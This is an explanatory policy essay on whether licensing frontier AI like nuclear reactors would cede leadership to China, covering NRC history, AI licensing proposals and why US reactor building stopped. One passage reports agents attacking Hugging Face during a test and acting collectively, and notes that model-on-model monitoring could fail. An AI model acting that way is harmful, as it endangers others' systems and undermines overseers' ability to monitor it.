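# Would regulating AI like nuclear power cede leadership to China?

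## The claim and its premises

American opponents of strict AI rules often point to nuclear power. American companies built the world's largest fleet of commercial reactors, then largely stopped building in the 1980s. China started later and kept building. The opponents argue that federal licensing caused the American halt, and that licensing advanced AI would halt a more important industry and leave China ahead again.

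Licensing here means that nobody may go ahead until a regulator approves. A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that has licensed civilian reactors since 1975, before it can build or run a nuclear plant. The AI proposals apply the same idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Those companies train and run their models using large amounts of compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

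The leading American developers mostly keep their best models on their own machines and sell access, whereas many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The US government already tries to slow Chinese AI, whatever it decides about American AI. Since October 2022 it has used export controls, which limit sales of specified goods, technology or services to foreign buyers, to keep the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them out of China.

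### Who makes the argument

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has made the nuclear half of the argument most forcefully. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that the Precautionary Principle, the doctrine that society should hold back a technology while its dangers remain uncertain, was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. He called the result "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He recalled that President Richard Nixon's Project Independence had called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. Elsewhere in the manifesto he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and, without naming China, that "technologically weak liberal democracies lose to their autocratic rivals".

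Five months later he did, and he blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, which a16z published as *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), Andreessen said that America should build Nixon's thousand plants and that the NRC "guarantees that won't happen". He also described China as the only other country with critical mass in AI and energy. In remarks that circulated in June 2026, and that *Terrifying an entire generation with the illusion of scarcity* (2026) reproduces, he said that the NRC had made it its purpose "to stop nuclear power plants from getting built" and that the number built out of the thousand "rounds to zero".

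This account simplifies the history. Gerald Ford, not Nixon, signed the law that created the NRC, in October 1974. The new agency took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had issued licences since the 1950s, so utilities built the existing American fleet under licences too. Andreessen's own firm, a16z, was more careful about the cause of the halt. It attributed the halt to "complex reasons" and said that success in nuclear power depends mainly on project management, financing and policy.

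Politicians and officials who invoke China mostly don't mention nuclear power. David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that the United States could lose its lead of six to nine months through overregulation, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of rival companies agreed. When reporters in Ireland asked President Donald Trump the next day whether it should, he said "we can put guardrails" but that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) recounts that he repeated the slogan on social media eight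 days later, this time naming China as the main threat. Senator Ted Cruz said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots", as quoted by Phillips (2026) in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*.

Economists at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, make the same case with a different historical example, nineteenth-century China. They write that China resisted railways and factories for fear of social upheaval and within decades was outmatched in trade and war. They argue that America would repeat the mistake by overregulating AI.

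The full argument therefore combines Andreessen's comparison with nuclear reactors and a worry about China raised by a much larger group. The nuclear record can also be read as supporting the opposite conclusion. Emily de La Bruyère (2025), a China specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, credits the federal framework for nuclear technology with helping America to innovate and lead for generations. She points out that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 both let private companies into the industry and placed them under a single federal regulator.

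### Six premises

Put together in a form that its defenders could accept, the argument runs as follows.

1. Licensing stopped American reactor building. It is not enough that licensing existed and building ceased; the rules must have done more of the work than construction costs, interest rates or weak demand for electricity.
2. That is why China now leads in reactor building. Chinese builders must owe their success to lighter or quicker regulation more than to state finance and a steady run of orders.
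3. Similar rules would slow AI similarly. This is the analogy proper, and it depends on how far approving a model resembles approving a power station.
4. China would not slow down. Its developers would keep their pace even if American ones lost theirs.
5. The lead is small enough to lose. A delay of some months matters only against a lead of comparable size.
6. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules prevent.

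The warnings from Sacks and Trump depend on only the last four premises. They use the reactor story as evidence that rules slow an industry down, and other evidence could replace it. Andreessen's version depends on the story much more, because the reactors are his only example of an American industry that licensing brought to a stop. Even if his nuclear history is entirely correct, it establishes nothing about AI unless someone shows that the two kinds of licence work alike.

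The argument is also an objection to requiring permission to build or release an AI model, not to regulation in general. Andreessen's advice to Cowen was "don't regulate the technology" but regulate its uses, most of which the law already covers. For example, a drug designed by an AI needs the same approval as any other drug before a company may sell it.

How much of the American lead such permission would use up depends on whether delays add up. Suppose that a review takes two months, the American lead is six months, and China's pace doesn't change. If developers can train the next model while the regulator examines the last one, every release comes two months late and the lead settles at four months. If each generation has to wait for the previous one to clear, the delay grows by two months a generation, and the lead is gone after three generations. A defender of the argument therefore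 has to say which kind of licensing is proposed, because a two-month review is tolerable if the delays don't add up and ruinous if they do.

The comparison of harms includes an unstated step, which Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, identifies in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026). He writes that people who reject regulation unless China joins expect America to fall behind if it alone restrains its developers. They also expect the rules to achieve nothing, because Chinese models would pose the same dangers. If they are right about the dangers, the rules would prevent almost no harm, and even a small loss of leadership would outweigh that benefit.

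Sunstein thinks this is true of some rules and false of many. Nobody says that American companies should be free to commit fraud or libel with AI until China punishes the same conduct, since American law prevents harm in America whatever China does. He would extend this reasoning to an AI regulatory commission for domestic harms such as cybersecurity breaches, provided it did not stifle useful innovation. Matt Reardon, a reader, commented on his essay that the dispute is about a different class of rules, those strict enough to guard against catastrophe, which directly affect the work that might decide a winner-take-all contest. Reardon has a point, because licensing of frontier models belongs to that class and Sunstein's analogy with fraud and air pollution does not cover it.

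### What "leadership" means

People who speak of losing the lead have at least three things in mind, and a licensing rule would affect each differently.

One is capability, meaning who has the best models. The six-to-nine-month figure from Sacks measures this. Capability matters most to those who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans at most intellectual work, and who believe that the first country to build it would gain a permanent advantage.

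Another standard for leadership is use, meaning whose models, chips and software the world runs on and how far they have spread through the economy. Sacks has defended this standard as well. He has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", a remark that the journalist Yi-Ling Liu quotes in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Andreessen gave America very high marks for invention, but he told Cowen that inventing a technology helps a country little if it cannot deploy it.

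The remaining sense is military. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that brought new technology into warfare fastest would win. The Hoover economists say the tools behind self-driving cars also improve weapons and intelligence analysis, so a rule aimed at commerce affects the armed forces too.

A country can lead in a technology's capability or military use without leading in its commercial use, as happened with nuclear technology in the United States. America invented much of the technology, and the NRC has no licensing power over the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, but the country stopped building power stations regularly. Even if the reactor precedent is sound, then, it is a precedent about deployment. An AI rule that held back public release would likewise threaten sales and adoption, but might leave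 a company's best unreleased model as good as ever. A rule that required approval before training would threaten capability directly. The effect on military use would depend on whether the law exempted it.

### Altman's proposal and the first reply

The best-known proposal to license frontier AI came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should set up an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also warned the senators that such rules might slow American industry enough for China or another country to move faster. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) later wrote that he had suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI.

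Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published the first full reply to the China objection, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", in *Foreign Affairs* that June. They argued that fears that regulation would let China surpass the United States were overblown. According to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Toner worked, their two main reasons were that Chinese AI lagged behind American AI and that Chinese developers, especially those making large language models (the systems behind chatbots), relied heavily on American research and technology.

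The essay assessed the situation in mid-2023, and one of its two grounds has held up better than the other. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that the Hoover economists describe as rivalling American ones. Sacks immediately cited it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the previous administration's order on AI. Any case for regulation that relies on China being well behind now needs a new measurement of the gap.

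The argument from dependence has held up better. An analysis reported in September 2026 in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* revived it, on the grounds that Chinese progress is so closely tied to American progress that regulating the American industry would slow both. The argument has some merit, but dependence protects the American lead less than it seems to. A developer who is nine months behind still has nine months of other people's results to learn from after the leader stops. Dependence makes it harder for China to overtake a slower America but does much less to prevent it from catching up, which may be enough to count as a loss for someone who cares about military advantage.

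### Who promoted the race story

Some critics answer the China argument by asking who profits from it. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on a paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces the tech industry's use of the argument back to 2017. That year Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up; one official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate over Facebook's handling of personal data, warned that restrictions on American innovation would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety testing of powerful models, Andreessen Horowitz told voters through a website it paid for that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm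 later joined OpenAI's Greg Brockman in launching a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies it said would help China.

This is good evidence that companies found the argument useful, though Liu grants that some of those who make it believe it. Accusations of self-interest come from all sides. RT's *Trump rejects AI giants’ warnings of existential threat* (2026) reported that when Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks accused their companies of acting as a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" that wanted the law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Established firms can gain from a licence that newcomers cannot afford. Chinese state media also have an interest. Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) presents Chinese experts who say that the American fixation on winning distorts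 policy. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic and paid for research centres that shaped the export controls.

If having a motive were enough to discredit a claim, every side's claims would fail. A reactor vendor who complained about slow licensing in 1978 had money at stake, but he may still have described his own timetable accurately. A speaker's interest is a reason to give little weight to unsupported claims, such as an estimate of a lead in months with no method given, and to look for evidence the speaker did not produce. It cannot show that China would slow down or that the lead is safe.

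Liu's stronger evidence does not depend on whether the executives are sincere. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI and focuses on getting AI into use across industry. Beijing also has not moved to pool the nation's compute in one project, which she considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. If she is right, the risk that China will sprint to AGI while American developers wait for licences is smaller than Washington tends to assume. This is less reassuring for anyone worried about whose AI the world will use, because China has chosen to compete for those users.

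## What nuclear licensing requires, and what it would mean for AI

A company that wants to run a power reactor in the United States must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about the design, the site, the staff and its own finances. It must do much of this before pouring any concrete that matters for safety, and NRC inspectors then monitor the plant for as long as it operates. Whether nuclear-style rules would slow AI in a similar way depends on which of these requirements they copied.

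### The steps to a licence

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics argued that no agency could do both honestly, and a law Ford signed in 1974 separated the two jobs. Research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, while the NRC kept only regulation. Opponents of licensing argue that this arrangement biases the NRC, because its staff would have to answer for an accident at a plant they had approved but not for delaying a sound one. Congress partly agreed in 2024, when it told the NRC to write efficiency into its mission.

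The licensing routes are named after the parts of the federal code that contain them. Part 50 is the oldest, and nearly all the reactors now running were licensed under it. The company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary description of the design and the accidents that might occur. When the plant is nearly finished, the company submits a final version and applies for an operating licence. By then it may have spent billions of dollars on a plant it is not yet allowed to operate.

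The NRC can also change its requirements during construction. It did so often after the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and crews had to redo finished work. Economists still disagree about how much this cost. Under its current rule on such changes, the agency must usually show that a new requirement would substantially improve safety and that the improvement justifies the cost.

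The NRC wrote Part 52 in 1989 to settle more of these questions early. Under it, the agency can certify a standard design once, for use at many sites, and then grant a combined licence covering construction and operation. Before the owner loads fuel, the agency checks the finished plant against tests listed in the licence. The drawback is that a builder who departs from the approved design may need a licence amendment. Part 53, which stems from a 2019 law, covers reactors of any type, including those cooled by gas or molten salt. It sets safety goals and gives designers more freedom in how they meet them.

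The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent body of experts, has traditionally examined applications alongside the NRC's staff. The law also requires a hearing on a construction permit even when nobody objects. Neighbours or campaign groups can force a further hearing if they show that the plant would affect them and raise a specific dispute. A panel of judges then decides the dispute on written evidence and testimony. The applicant pays for the staff's time by the hour, so every extra question from the staff adds to the bill as well as the delay. The hourly rate has been a little over $300 in recent years, and about half that for advanced reactors since late 2025.

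### Putting numbers on the danger

The NRC judges accidents partly by probabilistic risk assessment. Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, the safety specialists Guerra and Khlaaf trace the method to the engineer Chauncey Starr. In 1969, Starr set out a framework for weighing a technology's social benefits against its risks. The NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* applied the method to whole plants.

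Analysts list the failures that could start an accident and follow each one through the safety systems that might stop it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 times it is needed, that sequence damages the reactor's core once in a million years. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences, then estimate how much radioactivity would escape and how many people would fall ill or die. A common NRC benchmark is that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

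The 1975 study overlooked earthquakes and ageing equipment, and its component reliability figures were uncertain. The NRC backed away from it in 1979. In March of that year, equipment failures and misinformed operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that the study had ranked this type of accident among the most probable. The study's method regained its standing, and engineers began to take human error much more seriously.

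To estimate deaths from radiation doses, the NRC uses the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. The extra risk is R = kD, where D is the dose and k is a constant. NRC guidance from 2022 puts k at about 5.8 fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each rem, the American unit of dose. Someone who received the legal limit for the public, 0.1 rem in a year, would have an extra risk of fatal cancer of roughly 1 in 17,000. Under this model, 0.1 rem to each of 10,000 people counts as the same harm as 10 rem to each of 100.

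LNT is also the basis for ALARA, the rule that operators must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. If no dose is harmless, every reduction has some value, and the difficulty is deciding which reductions are reasonable. The same guidance values a statistical life at $9 million, so sparing one person one rem is worth 0.00058 × $9 million, or about $5,200. Shielding that costs much more than this per rem prevented is hard to justify.

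Critics of LNT reply that the evidence of harm below about 10 rem is weak and that cells repair much of the damage. Guerra and Khlaaf answer that the main international scientific bodies have repeatedly weighed these objections and kept the model, because the alternatives lack solid data on people exposed to low doses. Some studies find higher risks than LNT predicts. LNT can be the best available default without being proven at the very low doses where ALARA has most of its effect.

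### NuScale's two reviews

NuScale, an Oregon company, applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small 50-megawatt reactor. The application ran to about 12,000 pages. By the company's account, preparing it took more than $500 million and two million hours of labour, and NRC auditors had access to another two million pages of supporting material. Some of that money paid for engineering that any buyer would have demanded, so the $500 million figure overstates the cost of licensing alone.

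The NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017, and its staff finished the safety evaluation in August 2020. The agency did not turn the staff's approval into a formal rule until early 2023. Even then, it left three technical points, including the stability of the steam generators, for whoever applied to build a plant to resolve.

By that time NuScale had redesigned the reactor to produce 77 megawatts and needed a new approval. It got one in May 2025, less than two years after the NRC accepted the new application, which suggests that the staff work much faster on a design they already know. NuScale's first customer, a group of utilities based in Utah, cancelled its project in November 2023 after the expected price of the power rose. No one had applied to build the certified design for that project.

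### The order of May 2025 and the new rules

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months. It also directed the NRC to revise its regulations and reconsider the linear no-threshold (LNT) model of radiation risk and the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) standard for exposure, which it called unscientific. According to the order, the NRC tried to protect people from remote risks without counting what the country lost by having less nuclear power, and its hourly billing rewarded slow reviews.

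In October 2026, the NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under the order. The rule lets companies rely on evidence from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said good applications of this kind would help his staff work more efficiently (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants must still meet the NRC's own requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

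A week later the agency finalised three tracks for contested hearings, intended to settle most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months, Newsroom America reported. In November it limited the advisory committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant matters, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Larger changes were still proposals, including a 553-page rewrite that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called perhaps the most consequential in a generation, and a September proposal to drop what the agency considers outdated requirements for existing plants and new applicants.

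Guerra and Khlaaf object that the 18-month limit applies whether or not a design has any safety record. The NRC staff's technical review of NuScale's first design took more than three years, which partly supports their objection. They also object that the White House has offered no replacement for LNT, and that a February 2025 order weakened the NRC's independence by putting its rule-making under the president's budget office.

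Their most serious complaint concerns the Department of Energy, which has promised that designs it approves under a pilot programme "can and will be fast tracked" for NRC licences. Part of the department's job is to get reactors built. If its findings influence the NRC's reviews, an agency that promotes nuclear power will again help regulate it, which Congress tried to end in 1974. The new rule reduces this danger by leaving the final decision to the NRC, but how much that helps depends on how independent the NRC is.

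Andreessen uses reactors as an example to argue against licensing AI. The White House has cited the AI race as a reason to loosen the rules for reactors and license them more quickly. A companion order on rebuilding the nuclear industry referred to "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" and set a target of ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

### The same rules in AI terms

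Most parts of the reactor system have some equivalent in AI, though few of the equivalents are law.

| Reactor rule | Nearest AI equivalent | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | Approval before a large training run | Proposals |
| Operating licence | Approval before release or internal use | Proposals |
| Safety analysis report | Safety case: a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a model is safe for a stated use | Developers' own risk reports |
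| Dose limits and core-damage targets | Thresholds of capability or compute | No agreed measure of harm |
| ALARA | A duty to keep cutting risk below the threshold | Hardly discussed |
| Resident inspectors | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Voluntary |
| Reports of emergencies, within an hour | Incident reports | Some state laws |
| Compulsory insurance and a cap on liability | Ordinary lawsuits | No special scheme |

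The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is that AI has no common measure of harm. A rem of radiation exposure represents about the same expected harm whichever reactor it came from, so the NRC can compare designs and put a dollar value on improvements. Nobody has a similar conversion factor for turning an AI model's test scores into expected deaths or dollars. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier AI, lists two versions of this problem among its main obstacles: regulators would have to write a complete list of requirements for a safe model, and then devise experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them.

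Probabilistic risk assessment would also be hard to apply because it multiplies the probabilities of individual failures, which works only if the failures are independent or analysts know how they are linked. In a 2026 incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. A safeguard that relies on one copy of a model to catch another could fail just when it is needed, and regulators have no long operating record from which to estimate how often.

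Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, drew a different lesson from the same lack of measurement. She noted that nuclear regulators control every component of a plant, down to the concrete, because small faults combine into large ones. She wanted similar rigour for AI systems already in use but opposed a general licence. She argued that because AI uses ordinary software and hardware, a licence would cover far too much and reserve basic tools for a privileged few. That objection is weaker against a rule that covers only a handful of frontier companies. Her description of the danger from advanced AI as hypothetical is also harder to defend since the Hugging Face attack, although one incident doesn't provide the missing risk figures.

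Regulators would find it easier to require a safety case for AI than to judge one. AI companies and nuclear firms have begun using language models to help draft reactor licensing documents. Guerra and Khlaaf object to this because engineers come to understand a plant by working out the argument for its safety. The objection applies equally to an AI developer that asks a model to write the safety case for the model's own release.

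The resident inspectors whom the NRC has stationed at reactors since the late 1970s have a closer counterpart in AI. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. His company, Anthropic, has begun working with such evaluators, but the arrangement is voluntary, whereas NRC inspectors have the authority of a federal agency.

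The AI proposals differ from the nuclear model on liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund, and in return caps what they can owe after an accident. Congress passed it because private companies would not otherwise build reactors. Amodei says that obeying AI safety rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. Under his scheme, developers would bear the burden of regulation without the liability cap that reactor owners received.

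### From disclosure to a licence to train

People who write about governing AI often compare it to nuclear technology, but they seldom have the NRC in mind. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the comparison and found that domestic safety regulation was only one of four areas of interest, alongside the technology's early history, international security and international agreements. She also found that many authors use nuclear history as a warning or a source of ideas, which does not require the two technologies to be much alike.

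The mildest rules make developers publish their safety plans and report incidents, as some states already do. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safeguards improve, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

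They suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A score of 10 means the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity could help compare models tested on the same text, but it measures capability, and there is no known way to convert it into a measure of harm.

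The proposal also lacks a regulator. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that it did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". OpenAI did report pausing work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

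In his first essay, also from September, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with governments such as China's. In June he had asked for mandatory government testing, and a House bill introduced in July, H.R. 9925, contains a testing requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation*. Required testing amounts to licensing only if someone can forbid a release when the results are bad.

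In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for an independent body that would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or use AI in high-risk settings. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The framework was a short outline and did not require separate federal approval for each training run.

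*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November, proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and controls on the general pace of progress. The technology commentator Michael Parekh explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that, under the proposal, government could block an internal training run as well as a release, and the controls on pace would stop models whose safety had not kept up with their capability. He calls the combination "something close to a license to train". Amodei prefers these safety thresholds to a cap on compute because they reward developers for making models safer.

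The speed limit, which would make a company wait after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one, is the part most likely to produce delays that add up. Amodei recommends a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks development should stop altogether, found the voluntary wait absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, a 14-day wait adds at most 84 days and a 90-day wait at most 540. The true delay would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime. Even so, the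 legal wait could use up a lead of six to nine months if Chinese developers did not wait too. Amodei claims that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, but he assumes coordination, and he would keep export controls on China in place.

*Certified Safe* comes closest to full licensing, but it bases its procedure on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A company would need authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of compute, and to get it would have to describe the model, its schedule, its security and its expected capabilities. During training, the regulator would draw up requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. It could deploy the model only after passing, and would have continuing duties afterwards. *Certified Safe* concedes that a company might evade these rules by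 using a model internally without permission, and that a compute threshold might catch harmless models.

None of these proposals includes the whole reactor system, with its public hearings, its control of every component and its duty to reduce risk below the legal limit, but they could still be slow. An 18-month review, which is fast for a reactor, would last longer than the American lead that Sacks described. A deadline like those in drug regulation could limit the delay. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject a new drug, and that Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. For AI, 60 days would be tolerable if the delays did not add up, but 180 days would use up nearly all of a six-month lead.

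## Why American reactor building stopped

American utilities and government agencies ordered 259 nuclear power units between 1953 and 1978 and eventually cancelled 124. The counts below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. A full-power operating licence is the nearest measure of completion.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Full-power licences | Events |
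|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–65 | 14 | 0 | 12 | |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 2 | |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 3 | |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 4 | |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 3 | |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 2 | Calvert Cliffs ruling |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 6 | |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 15 | Growth in electricity demand slows; Project Independence |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 15 | |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 2 | NRC opens; Browns Ferry fire |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 7 | |
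| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 4 | |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 4 | |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Three Mile Island |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 2 | |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 4 | |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 4 | |
| 1983–89 | 0 | 19 | 37 | |
| 1990–2003 | 0 | 4 | 4 | |

Utilities placed 246 of the 259 reactor orders before the NRC opened in January 1975. Orders fell from 42 in 1973 to 4 in 1975, too early for the new agency to have caused much of the decline. In its first five years, the NRC issued 48 construction permits, while utilities ordered 13 reactors. By 1996 it had also issued 68 full-power licences. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Andreessen's remark that the NRC made it its purpose to stop plants from getting built.

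He could correctly answer that none of those 13 orders produced a working reactor, and that the law Ford signed in 1974 gave the NRC rules that the Atomic Energy Commission had already been tightening. *Can Nuclear Power Compete?* (2005) recounts that a federal court ruled in the 1971 Calvert Cliffs case that reactors needed environmental impact statements. The commission issued only 4 construction permits that year, down from 10 the year before. So the dates fit a complaint about federal licensing in general better than one about the NRC. But utilities placed more orders in 1972 and 1973 than in any other years, when the rules were already getting stricter.

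The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also came too late to explain the end of orders. By the end of 1978 utilities had already cancelled 53 units, or 43% of all eventual cancellations. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, give a similar figure, 40%, and argue that the industry was in serious trouble before the accident. Ted Nordhaus, in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, says the country stopped building because the accident sent costs soaring at the plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet. His explanation works better for the unfinished plants than for the end of orders, since utilities cancelled 71 more units from 1979 onwards.

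Andreessen's figure of a thousand plants comes from Project Independence, which dates from November 1973, three weeks after Arab oil producers began their embargo. Nixon asked the Atomic Energy Commission to help cut the time needed to bring a reactor into service from ten years to six, so he already thought licensing was too slow. Reaching a thousand reactors by 2000 would have required adding about 38 a year for 25 years, close to the record for orders in a single year. In 2000 the country's 104 reactors produced 19.8% of its electricity, so a thousand like them would have produced nearly twice the country's total output. The target made sense only if demand kept growing as fast as it had in the 1960s.

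### Demand and money

Electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report on nuclear power by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions. At the slower rate, demand takes 27 years to double instead of ten. Most utilities had forecast demand by extending the earlier trend, so they had ordered more plants than they needed. Their reserve margin, the capacity they held beyond peak demand, rose from about 21% in 1973 to about 37% before falling to 33%.

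Utilities were also running out of ways to pay for reactors. At the start of the 1970s, almost 80% of them had one of the top two bond ratings. By the early 1980s, none had the highest rating and fewer than a quarter had the second. In 1981 their shares sold on average for 70% of book value, so issuing new shares to finance a reactor diluted existing owners' holdings.

Nuclear licensing cannot explain why utilities also cancelled coal plants. But they cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units, partly because of cost. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, after adjusting for inflation, nuclear plants due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those finished in 1971, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled. Coal plants also took 40 to 50% less time to build, so a utility unsure of future demand could wait longer before committing to one.

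The Washington Public Power Supply System, nicknamed "Whoops", had most of these troubles. It began five reactors in 1973. *How to Scale Nuclear Power* (McEntush 2023) reports that the designs were similar but not standardised, and that different crews assembled parts from different suppliers. Only one reactor ever ran. The owners postponed another indefinitely when it was 60% complete, after an investment of $2.1 billion. OTA pictured that reactor on the cover of its report and described nuclear power as "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider".

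### What made reactors expensive

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive, contrary to some analysts' view that reactor costs rise whoever regulates them. The paper compares overnight construction costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built at once with no interest to pay. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, and the United States was an outlier. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power and where two of the three researchers worked, suggests that standard designs, single developers, several reactors on one site and stable regulation all help to keep costs down. It leaves separating these causes to later research.

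Koomey and colleagues object that only South Korea's costs clearly fell in the modern era, and that the Korean figures are unaudited and come from the country's own utility. They also think it makes no economic sense to leave out interest on a plant that takes a decade to build. That second criticism may strengthen the case against the regulators, because wherever rules delayed construction, they also added to the interest. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that interest made up about 65% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from about 35% a decade earlier.

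The physicist Bernard Cohen argued at length that regulators had driven up construction costs in a 1990 book chapter, which a blog reposted as *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012). He questioned critics' claim that the builders were incompetent, since the same builders had worked far more cheaply a few years earlier. Chicago's utility, Commonwealth Edison, finished its Dresden plants in 1970–71 for $146 a kilowatt and its Byron and Braidwood plants in 1985–87 for $1,880, not adjusted for inflation.

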